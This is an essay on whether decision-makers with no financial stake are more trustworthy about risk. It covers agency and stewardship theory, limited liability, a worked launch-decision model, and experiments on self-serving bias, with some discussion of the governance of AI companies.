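# Does Having No Financial Stake Make Decision-Makers More Trustworthy About Risk?

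## What does it mean to have no stake, and to be trustworthy about risk?

A person has a financial stake in a decision when their pay, or the value of something they own, depends on how the decision turns out. Someone without such a stake is disinterested. Many institutions expect people who decide about danger or the rights of others to be disinterested. Judges withdraw from cases that affect their own investments, and officials who oversee an industry may have to divest, meaning sell a holding, donate it or never accept it. This expectation now extends to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Fox News reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. At its rival Anthropic, trustees without shares elect most of the directors.

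The strongest argument for disinterest is that decision-makers who cannot profit from a dangerous project have no financial reason to play down its risks. An owner, who gets richer if the project succeeds, has a reason to believe that the danger is small, to tell others that it is small, and to press on when it is not. Disinterested decision-makers will still make mistakes, but their errors should fall in both directions instead of leaning towards "safe enough", and outsiders can take their assessments at face value without working out how far to discount them.

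Honest owners can still have a conflict of interest. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a National Academies committee on American medicine, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as a researcher's income, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest actually affects anyone's judgment. It adds that even small gifts may sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence.

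The same committee also counted professional advancement, personal recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. It defended the usual focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, and expressly not because money corrupts more than the other interests. Someone with no financial stake can therefore still have strong motives. Robison (2023) reports in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman himself spoke of other "selfish" benefits from the job. The committee also gave conflict-of-interest rules two purposes, sound judgment and public confidence in that judgment. A leader who gives up shares could well gain public confidence without achieving sound judgment.

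### Kinds of stake

Economists call the party whose interests a decision should serve the principal, and the person who decides on its behalf the agent. According to agency theory, agents pursue their own interests unless someone monitors them or pays them suitably, while according to stewardship theory, some managers identify with their organisation and serve it best when trusted. The theories differ on how much an agent's stake matters, but in both, its effect depends on what the agent gains if the venture succeeds (the upside) and loses if it fails (the downside).

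| Stake | If the venture succeeds | If the venture fails badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | No change | No change, unless the job goes |
| Shares | Gain in line with the company's value | Loss of the shares' value, and no more |
| Stock options (rights to buy shares at a preset price) | Gain on any rise above that price | Options become worthless; a deeper fall costs nothing extra |
| Pension or deferred pay that the company owes | Little beyond the promised sum | Loss of some or all of the promised sum |
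| Holdings in suppliers or partners | Gain from added business | Loss of that business |
| Expected future jobs | Better offers, if employers credit the person | Worse offers, if employers blame the person |

A fixed salary comes closest to no stake at all, but it removes the financial motive to stop a danger as well as the motive to let one pass. A Cato Institute article on paying bank examiners for performance observes that an examiner's salary does not depend on keeping banks from failing, while trying to curb a bank's risk-taking may hurt the examiner personally.

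In theory, stock options can either encourage or discourage risk-taking. Their holders share in the gains and escape most of the losses, which gives them a reason to gamble. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) explain in *Executive Compensation* that bigger swings in the share price make an option more valuable, but that a cautious manager whose options have already gained value may prefer to protect those gains.

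Pensions and deferred pay work more like a loan from the executive to the company. When Jack Welch retired from General Electric, the company owed him $170 million in these forms, according to Sundaram and Yermack's *Pay Me Later* (2005). They studied 237 large American firms from 1996 to 2002 and measured how far each was from defaulting on its debts. Firms were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations further from default when the chief executive's ratio of this debt to shares and options was higher than the company's own ratio of debt to equity. Two executives with equally large stakes in the same company can therefore have opposite reasons to care about its risks.

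The stakes in the last two rows of the table are easy to miss because neither involves owning any part of the organisation concerned. An official or a chief executive may hold shares in a firm that sells to it. Expected jobs are even harder to give up than such shares. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) showed how concern for a future career can shape effort and decisions even when no contract links pay to results. This concern can be strong enough that people accept lower pay. US federal employees whose base salary passes a threshold may not contact their old agency about its business for a year after they leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) found employees clustering just below that threshold, as they would if they were protecting their chances of a private job. By the ordinary test, these officials have no financial stake in the firms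 they regulate, yet in the 13 agencies where this clustering occurs, 32% of employees forgo about 5% of their potential wage, according to a summary of the work by the business school Drexel LeBow, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023).

### Four abilities that can come apart

A decision-maker who is trustworthy about risk must at least estimate the danger accurately, give harm to others due weight, report the estimate candidly, and act on it.

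For example, a mechanic paid a fixed wage to maintain a school's buses might inspect one and correctly judge that its brakes may fail before spring. She worries about the children, but the head teacher dislikes bad news and the mechanic wants to avoid a scene, so she writes "satisfactory" on the form and the bus goes out on Monday. She has no financial stake in the decision, yet she has only the first two abilities and lacks the other two.

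The case for disinterest is stronger for some of the four abilities than for others. Giving up a stake removes one reason to make wishful estimates and one reason to keep quiet about unfavorable ones. It does not supply technical knowledge or make anyone care about strangers. Acting on a warning may also take authority that a disinterested adviser lacks, or a willingness to lose the post. A finding that people without a stake give less slanted estimates therefore does not show that they have the other abilities.

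### Harm to outsiders

The second ability, weighing harm to others, matters most where an organisation can harm people outside it without paying for the damage. Company law adds to this external harm through limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose only what they invested. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) write, "No one risks more than he invests." A person who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100.

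A court can order a company to pay for the harm it does, but it cannot collect money the company does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

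The distortion can greatly raise the break-even probability, which is the chance of disaster at which a decision-maker is indifferent between going ahead and holding back. Suppose the plant would earn the utility $20 million without an accident, and an accident would do $5 billion of damage. The utility can lose only its $100 million, so it breaks even at 20 ÷ (20 + 100), or about 17%. If we count all the damage but ignore what the electricity is worth to customers, the figure is 20 ÷ (20 + 5,000), or about 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 17%, the owners gain on average by building the plant, while the public loses. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude more generally in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that a hazardous company can be worth owning even when its value to society is negative.

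A manager whose shares match the owners' interests perfectly will therefore aim at 17%. Banks are the best-known case. Bebchuk (2012) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk* that bank executives share in ordinary shareholders' gains but, once losses exceed the shareholders' capital, bear none of the losses that fall on bondholders, depositors or the government. He argued that this would remain true even if executives cared only about long-term shareholders. For a manager on a flat salary, gain and loss are both zero, so the formula gives no answer and the decision depends on whatever the manager cares about besides money.

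People disagree about how much harm limited liability does in practice. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) cites an estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of American output, and lists AI among the technologies that could make the problem worse. Defenders reply that limited liability lets people invest small sums in many companies without monitoring them, and that companies which leave their victims unpaid are hard to find. The second argument has some force for everyday accidents but much less for rare catastrophes, because we would expect to find no unpaid victims until a catastrophe happened.

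AI fits the pattern closely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument about catastrophic risk, whose cost does not enter into companies' decisions to release and enlarge their systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a penalty for causing an existential catastrophe is useless because nobody would be alive to pay it. Leaders with no financial stake also face pressure to go ahead, because they still have to keep the company alive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that for many AI firms the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, rather than rare and very large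 liabilities.

### Too much caution

How often decision-makers say no is a poor measure of their trustworthiness about risk, since a person who calls everything dangerous has estimated nothing. Shavell's model makes this point precise. Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident once they are in place, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The right level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*. Below that level, another dollar of precaution would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, less. When *L* is enormous, the formula justifies a great deal of care, so a charge of over-caution is harder to sustain against someone worried about mass death than against someone worried about minor accidents. But even someone worried about mass death can be too cautious, because delaying a vaccine also harms people other than the decision-maker.

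Some financial stakes can make people too cautious. Sundaram and Yermack warn that very large pension holdings may make a chief executive overly conservative, and Edmans and colleagues note that managers with much of their wealth locked up in the company may turn down risky projects that would have created value. Companies grant stock options partly to offset this caution. A leader who has given up all upside is in a similar position to the executive with the pension, with a job and a reputation to lose and no financial gain from a risk that pays off. If those losses weigh heavily, removing the upside could replace a bias towards risk with a bias towards inaction, though the public may want that bias in a nuclear inspector.

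### Why the evidence is hard to read

Comparing people who have stakes with people who do not is an unreliable way to learn what stakes do, because nobody hands them out at random. Edmans and colleagues call it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify what pay contracts cause, because boards and executives design each contract around facts about the person and the firm that researchers cannot see. They cite evidence that overconfident managers receive more options. If firms whose chiefs hold many options take more risks, the options may be responsible, or overconfidence may explain both the options and the risk-taking.

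This selection problem is at least as serious for people with no financial stake. Someone who turns down shares may already be rich, care little about money, or want something else from the job, and any of these could affect how they handle danger. The organisations differ too. In the study of US regulators, agencies whose staff keep their options for private-sector jobs open impose 51% fewer regulations than the others. But these agencies also have more autonomy and less supervision from elected officials, and they oversee better-paid industries, so future jobs cannot account for the whole gap. The clustering below the salary threshold is better evidence because it appears exactly where the restrictions begin, but it shows only that officials value their job prospects, not that they regulate more leniently. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that movement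 between government and industry can help or hurt regulation, depending on the agency and the job the official moves to.

Chance or an outside rule rarely changes someone's stake while leaving everything else the same. Edmans and colleagues know of almost no such cases for executive pay, but they also warn that researchers who insist on them end up with narrow questions or bogus methods. A before-and-after comparison of the same people under a new pay rule deserves more weight than a comparison between a charity's director and an oil company's, however large the difference.

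## What do agency theory and stewardship theory predict?

Clean comparisons between people with and without a stake are rare, so arguments about disinterested leaders rely heavily on theory. Economists developed agency theory in the 1970s and early 1980s to explain why managers who run other people's companies often disappoint the owners. Management scholars proposed stewardship theory about a decade later because they thought agency theory described many managers wrongly. Both theories mainly concern how well managers serve an organisation's owners, so applying them to risks to the public takes some extra work.

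### Agency theory

Modern agency theory dates from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which examines what it costs a principal to hand decisions to an agent whose interests differ. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, known as bonding. Some loss will remain, because preventing every self-interested decision would cost too much. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and this residual loss.

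Jensen and Meckling's main example is a man who runs and wholly owns a company. Every dollar of company money he spends on his own comfort costs him a dollar. If he sells 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more. These comforts include thick carpets, gifts to charity, the respect of employees and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

Buyers of the shares can anticipate this. Suppose the company is worth $10 million under a sole owner but will be worth only $9 million once he has sold 40% of it. Buyers will then pay $3.6 million for their 40%, and his remaining shares will be worth $5.4 million, leaving him with a total of $9 million. Because the seller bears the whole loss, it is in his interest to accept audits and other checks that reassure buyers. People who are exposed to the company's risks but don't buy its shares lack this protection. Residents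 downstream from a chemical works, for example, are not buying shares in it, so they cannot offer a lower price when the owner is careless.

If the manager sells all his shares but keeps his job, spending company money on comforts costs him nothing. Agency theory therefore does not treat a leader without shares as neutral, because he can still pursue the job's other rewards at the company's expense. The effect on risk depends on what those rewards are. Spending on office comforts is harmless, but a leader who enjoys being first with a powerful technology may take risks by hurrying.

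Jensen and Meckling thought reduced effort was probably a more serious problem than spending on comforts. As a manager's share falls, so does the reason to work hard at finding profitable new ventures, and the manager may avoid them to escape the trouble and anxiety of learning about new technologies. On this account, managers without shares take fewer risks because they make less effort. The public might welcome that if a company's product is dangerous, but such managers may also make less effort to find out whether it is. Jensen and Meckling add that borrowing gives owner-managers a reason to gamble, since lenders bear much of the loss if the gamble fails.

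Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations such as large companies, mutual savings banks, universities and charities survive when their leaders bear little of the financial result of their own decisions. They divided the process into four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result and rewarding or punishing the people responsible. Proposing and carrying out make up decision management, while approving and checking make up decision control. Fama and Jensen argued that where managers have little stake, different people must handle management and control. Where the same few people do both, as in a small family business, they usually own the business, and their ownership takes the place of outside checks.

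In a large company, a board of directors does the checking, backed by the threat of a takeover. Fama and Jensen thought outside directors would do the job even for small fees, because most are senior managers elsewhere and want a reputation for good judgment. Nobody can take over a charity by buying its shares, so charities give few if any of their own staff a vote on the board and fill it largely with substantial donors who serve without pay. Their gifts show other donors that they take the task seriously.

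Fama and Jensen take a less favorable view of disinterest than the popular one. They see a chief executive with no stake as a problem that calls for someone else with the power to say no. That person need not have a large stake either, provided that reputation or commitment to the cause gives them a reason to look closely. But the boards Fama and Jensen describe protect the money of shareholders or donors. A board that does this perfectly may still approve a profitable project that endangers everyone else.

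Their evidence is also weaker for rare disasters than for everyday waste. They take the survival of organisations with these arrangements as evidence that the arrangements work, since competition favours whichever form delivers a product at the lowest price while covering its costs. A wasteful company will lose customers within a few years, but one that runs a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a better than even chance of avoiding one for 50 years, and may look like the most efficient firm in its industry throughout.

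According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that people's differing objectives create conflicts that cost organisations money, and that different forms of organisation suit different activities because they affect those costs differently. Agency theory therefore has no general rule about whether leaders should own shares.

### Why managers may be too cautious for shareholders

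Managers who have much of their wealth in one company, and whose jobs and skills are tied to it, may avoid risks that investors would welcome, because an investor can spread savings over a hundred companies and hardly notice if one fails.

Amihud and Lev's *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (1981) applied this to companies that buy unrelated businesses. An ice cream maker that buys an umbrella maker will have steadier profits, which makes the chief executive's job safer. Its shareholders gain little, since they could have bought shares in both companies themselves. Amihud and Lev found that companies made more of these mergers when they had no large shareholder who could restrain the managers. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin re-examined the finding in 1998 and disputed it. Even if the finding holds, managers may have bought unrelated businesses because they wanted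 to run a bigger company, rather than out of caution.

Owning more of the company can make this caution worse. Fama and Jensen point out that people who must keep their wealth in the business they run place a lower value on uncertain income than investors who can spread their risks, and so invest less in risky projects.

Stock options, by contrast, can encourage risk-taking. Suppose a chief executive holds options to buy shares at $100. A safe plan would bring the share price to $110 for certain. A risky plan would bring it to either $150 or $60 with equal probability, for an average of $105. Shareholders do better on average with the safe plan, but each option pays $10 under the safe plan and an average of $25 under the risky one. Many studies of executive pay have tested how strongly managers respond to such incentives. A leader who gives up both shares and options loses some reasons to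 take risks and some reasons to avoid them, so the net effect depends on what the pay package contained.

### Stewardship theory

The first major dispute between the two theories was over whether a chief executive should also chair the board. Agency theory implies that different people should hold the two jobs, because a chief executive who chaired the board would be supervising himself or herself. If managers are stewards who already want what shareholders want, splitting the jobs only blurs authority and slows them down. *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (Donaldson and Davis, 1991) compared the two predictions against shareholder returns and return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital). The results did not support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory.

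Other studies of the same question disagreed with one another. Boyd (1995), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, suggested that both theories could be right, but in different business environments. Among 192 firms in 12 industries, combining the two jobs went with better performance in some environments and worse performance in others. These comparisons share the selection problem that affects most research on stakes, because boards may give both jobs to people who have already done well. They also measure returns to shareholders, and a company can earn excellent returns while endangering its neighbours.

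Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997), in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, tried to reconcile the theories by specifying when a manager will behave as an agent and when as a steward. In their account, managers are more likely to act as stewards if they find their reward in the work itself, identify with the organisation and its goals, and influence people through expertise and respect more than through rank. Stewardship is also more likely where managers involve people in decisions instead of controlling them, where the culture values the group above the individual, and where there is little distance between the powerful and everyone else.

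In their model, the principal and the manager each choose what kind of relationship to have, and neither can be sure what the other will choose.

| | Manager behaves as an agent | Manager behaves as a steward |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal monitors and controls** | Each expects self-interest from the other, and the checks limit the losses | The manager feels betrayed and grows frustrated |
| **Principal trusts and empowers** | The manager takes advantage, and the principal feels betrayed | The organisation performs at its best |

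Trusting the wrong person is, in their words, "analogous to turning the hen house over to the fox". A principal who cannot tell self-interested agents from stewards may sensibly choose control, even though this gives up the best outcome in the table. Trust is harder to justify when the possible loss is a catastrophe, because no amount of extra performance from stewards would make up for the harm one self-interested agent could cause.

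Some studies have tested the model. Davis, Frankforter and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory*, surveyed chief executives and directors at 100 listed American companies and found three variables that predicted which chief executives behaved like stewards. Madison, Kellermanns and Munyon (2017), in *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms*, questioned the chief executive, a family employee and a non-family employee at each of 77 family firms. They measured how much each firm relied on monitoring and incentive pay, how much it relied on involvement and shared purpose, and how much shirking and other self-serving behaviour occurred. Self-serving behaviour was most common in firms with plenty of shared purpose and little monitoring. It was least common in firms with high levels of both, which also performed best. The researchers had expected adding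 trust to strong controls to make behaviour somewhat worse, but they found the opposite.

That result is evidence against the fear that supervision always makes good people behave worse. However, it comes from small private firms surveyed at one time, and shirking at work is very different from misjudging a rare danger.

Stewardship theory implies that a steward can serve well without shares. It does not imply that giving up shares turns anyone into a steward, because a self-interested manager who gives them up will look for other rewards.

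### How pay can drive out other motives

The economist Bruno Frey argued that financial incentives can do harm even when they reward the right behavior, because they weaken the motives people already had. He called this crowding out. In 1993 he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss communities whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby. About half said yes. When the question included an offer of yearly compensation, only about a quarter did. Frey's explanation was that people who had thought of acceptance as a civic duty now saw it as a sale and found the payment too low. Some may also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had supposed.

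Davis and colleagues expected something similar inside organisations, and Madison and colleagues cite further arguments that controls meant for self-interested managers can offend stewards and lead people to focus on individual goals and cooperate less. If this is right, a safety officer who receives a bonus for every month without an accident may begin to think about the bonus and may not report a near miss that nobody else noticed. A flat salary would leave intact any sense of duty the officer already had.

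Pay can also affect who takes the job. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models organisations with a mission, such as schools and charities, whose workers may care about that mission. A worker who shares the employer's mission will work hard for a smaller bonus than one who does not, so employers and workers both gain when they are matched by mission. By the same reasoning, very high pay will attract people who want to be rich, and the applicants for a post with modest pay will mostly be people who want to do the work.

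Low pay filters out people motivated by greed, but this only partly helps with decisions about danger. Those willing to run a hazardous project for a modest salary may be the people who care most about safety, or the people who most want the project to succeed. An engineer who has dreamed since childhood of sending people to Mars can want a launch to go ahead without owning shares in the rocket company, and can find it just as hard to call off as a shareholder would.

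### Loyalty to the organisation and loyalty to the public

Agency theory has drawn criticism since its early years, mainly for its narrow picture of human motives. Eisenhardt (1989) reviewed the research in *Agency Theory* and called the theory controversial but empirically valid, particularly when combined with other perspectives. The criticism about motives is partly unfair to Jensen and Meckling, whose model includes a manager who enjoys respect, friendship and giving to charity. But a theory that counts every motive as self-interest can explain almost any decision after the fact. It makes a firm prediction only if someone specifies in advance which motives matter and how much.

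A more serious limit for this question is that agency theorists usually treat the shareholders as the principal. They worry about managers who betray the owners, but outsiders may suffer most when managers and owners agree. At a company like Shavell's electric utility, a manager who does exactly what the owners want adds to the danger for outsiders. Owners may even press a reluctant manager to take the risk, and replace one who refuses.

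One difficulty for stewardship theory is that stewards are hard to identify. Krzeminska and Zeyen (2016), in *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships*, point out that motives are hidden and that applicants can fake them. Choosing people who resemble oneself does not work well, although it feels reliable. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because an organisation built on trust has few bonuses or controls to influence someone who turns out not to be a steward. One of their examples is Dialogue Social Enterprise, a German organisation whose exhibitions employ blind guides. It screens its partners so carefully that an average of two years passes between first contact and a signed contract, and it had only 25 permanent exhibitions two decades after it began to franchise them. A company trying to reach the market before its competitors would be unlikely to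 choose its leaders so slowly.

Krzeminska and Zeyen also found that the research on stewardship was thin, inconsistent in what it measured, and too optimistic about the results. They cite earlier work warning that stewards can fall into groupthink and escalating commitment, or putting more and more into a failing course of action. Both faults matter for risk because a team of devoted people who trust one another may be the least likely to ask whether the whole project is a mistake.

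Even a perfect steward may be loyal to the wrong party. Suppose the director of a chemical works has worked there for thirty years and loves the place, but owns none of it. When a report suggests that the works may be poisoning a river, the director sees a threat to the company and to two thousand jobs, and asks for another study. Stewardship theory would class the director as a success for putting the organisation first. Some scholars define stewardship more broadly. Hernandez (2007), in *Stewardship*, describes it as leadership that places the long-term interests of stockholders and other stakeholders ahead of the leader's own. If those stakeholders include the people downstream, the director has failed. But a leader who tries to serve everyone must still decide whose interests come first when they conflict.

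### A model of the decision to launch

A small model with invented numbers can show how these motives combine. A leader must decide whether to launch a product that has a chance *p* of causing a disaster. Success would bring the firm a gain *G*, and a disaster would bring it a loss *F*. The leader owns a share *s* of the firm. Success would also give the leader status worth *B*, while failure would bring a personal loss *L*, such as the end of a career. A disaster would do harm *H* to outsiders, and the leader gives this harm a weight *m*, which is 0 for someone who ignores strangers and 1 for someone who treats their losses as his or her own. The leader launches if

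(1 − *p*)(*sG* + *B*) > *p*(*sF* + *L* + *mH*)

The left side is what the leader can expect to gain, and the right side is what the leader can expect to lose. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even probability:

*p*\* = (*sG* + *B*) ÷ (*sG* + *B* + *sF* + *L* + *mH*)

A higher figure means a greater appetite for risk.

In millions of dollars, let *G* be 100, *F* 50, *H* 1,000, and *B* and *L* 1 each. Let *m* be 0.01, so the leader gives a stranger's loss one-hundredth of its full weight. With 5% of the shares, the leader has 6 to gain and 13.5 to lose, and breaks even when the chance of a loss is 6 ÷ 19.5, or 30.8%. Without shares, the leader has 1 to gain and 11 to lose, and breaks even at 8.3%. If we count the firm's gain, the firm's loss and the external harm in full, but not the leader's private gains and losses, the break-even point is 100 ÷ 1,150, or 8.7%. In this case, divesting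 brings a reckless leader close to the level that would be best for everyone together.

| Case | Break-even with 5% of shares | Break-even with no shares |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 30.8% | 8.3% |
| Same, but status is worth 10 | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| Same as the first case, but the leader ignores outsiders (*m* = 0) | 63.2% | 50% |
| Firm has little to gain and much to lose (*G* = 20, *F* = 100, *B* = *L* = 1, *m* = 0) | 25% | 50% |
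| Only money matters (*G* = 100, *F* = 50; *B*, *L* and *m* all 0) | 66.7% | No answer |

The good result in the first case depends on the leader's other motives. If success brings status worth 10 instead of 1, giving up the shares barely helps, because status alone makes the launch attractive. So evidence on how much people value status and control matters as much here as evidence on pay.

In the fourth case, divesting makes the leader more reckless. The firm has little to gain from the launch and a great deal to lose, as an old company with a valuable name might, so the leader's shares were a reason to hold back. In general, giving up shares lowers the break-even probability only if *G* ÷ *F* is greater than *B* ÷ (*L* + *mH*), which means that the shares favour launching more strongly than the leader's other motives do. With the other numbers of the first case, the two ratios are equal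 when status is worth 22. If status is worth more than that, a leader without shares takes more risk than one who has them.

The last row shows that the size of a stake has no effect on a leader who cares about nothing else. When *B*, *L* and *m* are all zero, *s* cancels out of the inequality and the break-even probability is *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*). A leader who owns half the company and one who owns a thousandth of it will both accept up to a 66.7% chance of disaster. At exactly zero shares, both sides are zero and the model gives no answer. Reducing a stake lowers the break-even probability only by giving the leader's other motives more relative weight. In the first case, cutting the holding from 5% to 1% lowers it to 14.8%.

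The form of the stake also matters. If the leader in the first case holds options instead of shares, with the same gain on success but no loss on failure, the term *sF* disappears and the figure rises from 30.8% to 35.3%.

A steward who identifies completely with the company would count its whole gain and loss as personal, regardless of how many shares he or she held. If the other numbers from the first case stay the same, the steward has 101 to gain and 61 to lose, and breaks even at 62.3%. This is about twice the figure for the self-interested leader with 5% of the shares. The steward's figure would change only with greater concern for outsiders, not with divestment.

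A leader without shares can also be too cautious. One who gives outsiders' losses their full weight breaks even at a risk of about 0.1%, far below the 8.7% break-even point when all harms and benefits are counted. The gap arises because this leader has almost no reason to care about the launch's benefits. A leader who cared equally about the benefits to other people would come much closer to 8.7%.

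All these figures assume that the leader knows the true chance of disaster. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a leader who breaks even at 8.3% will still launch a product with a 20% chance of disaster if he or she believes the chance is 5%.

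## Does a stake distort what people believe about a risk?

A stake can lead an owner to accept a danger in two ways. The owner may see the danger clearly and decide the profit is worth it, or may come to believe the danger is smaller than it is. Penalties can deter the first kind of owner but have much less effect on the second, who expects neither an accident nor a penalty.

Experimenters test whether people believe their slanted estimates or are only pretending to by asking for a private estimate and paying for accuracy. People who were pretending can then stop, because only the experimenter will see their answer and a correct one earns money. If their estimates stay slanted, they probably believe them.

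### Mock lawsuits

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, is the classic test of self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own favour. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed how much a real judge, given the same file, had awarded. The award was $30,560, and a guess within $5,000 of it earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

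Some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guess. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reports that plaintiffs who knew their side from the start guessed significantly higher than defendants who did, and that these pairs failed to settle more often than pairs who learned their side later. The bias was smaller among students who read first. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains the design on the grounds that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already formed. If that is right, a chief executive who gives up shares after ten years as an owner may keep the beliefs that ownership helped to form.

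In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students, who earned money or points towards their grade for accurate guesses. They asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In the other pairs, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was only $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect; they expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune.

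These students had a financial stake, but they had also been assigned a role, and the role may matter more than the money. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, against fewer than 20% of those on the other side. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect. The gap was wider among students who learned their side 30 minutes before the argument than among students who learned it five days ahead, before they had read any of the relevant law. This is evidence against slanted reading explaining the whole bias, because the students with five days had far more time for it.

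The size of the effect is also in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side before reading the case were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and the statistical analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the results were in the same direction.

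### Valuing a company for a flat fee

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran the experiments closest to the case of a leader without shares, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of the company's value. They earned $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

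Some advisers received a flat $9, others shared in their client's gains, and a third group hoped the client would reward them with future business. In private, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to this gap. But the 56 advisers were split across three pay schemes and two sides, with only nine or ten people in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

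Taking a side can distort people's estimates even when their pay doesn't depend on which side benefits. Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 112 people and paid every adviser a flat $9, but the two sides' private estimates still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The advisers earned nothing extra for a slanted answer, and they stood to lose the accuracy bonus by giving one. A chief executive with a fixed salary and no shares is in much the same position, because they still work for one side.

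The advisers knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. Leaders' sincere assurances that they have allowed for any bias are therefore poor evidence that they have.

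Professionals may be less prone to this distortion, but they still show it. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the rules were unclear. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of its accounts, compared with 21% among those who imagined working for an outside investor. All 139 had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably put them on guard against bias, so the difference might be larger in ordinary work. However, the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly.

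### Wishful thinking about prices

Isolating the effect of money on belief means removing other influences, such as having a client, arguing a case and taking pride in being right. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) came close to this in an experiment with 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics. The students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 more for every £1,000 the price was higher, and "bakers" earned £1 more for every £1,000 it was lower. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy, and neither could affect the price.

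Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. This gap is under 4% of the possible range, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). It excludes 13 students who admitted deliberately misreporting their predictions; including them lowers it to £390. Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap, which was £298 with the smaller bonus and £645 with the larger one. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance.

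This counts against the theory that people choose how optimistic to be by weighing the pleasure of hope against the harm of being wrong. That theory predicts that a bonus five times as large would cut the bias to a fifth. Mayraz prefers a model in which desires affect beliefs however harmful the error would be. The model multiplies the probability a person would otherwise give each outcome by e^(ψ*f*), where *f* is the person's payoff in that outcome and ψ measures the person's optimism, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

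Applied to a launch that ends in either success or disaster, the formula becomes

believed odds of disaster = unbiased odds × e^(−ψ*D*)

where *D* is how much better off the leader would be after a success than after a disaster. In the launch model above, *D* is *sG* + *B* + *sF* + *L* + *mH*, the bottom line of the break-even formula. Suppose ψ is just large enough that a leader with 5% of the shares sees a 20% risk as 10%. The other numbers are those of the first case, except that the last row gives outsiders' losses five times the weight.

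| Leader | *D* | How a 20% risk looks | Break-even risk as the leader sees it | True risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | 19.5 | 10% | 30.8% | 50% |
| No shares | 12 | 13.2% | 8.3% | 13% |
| No shares, more concern for outsiders | 52 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 14.6% |

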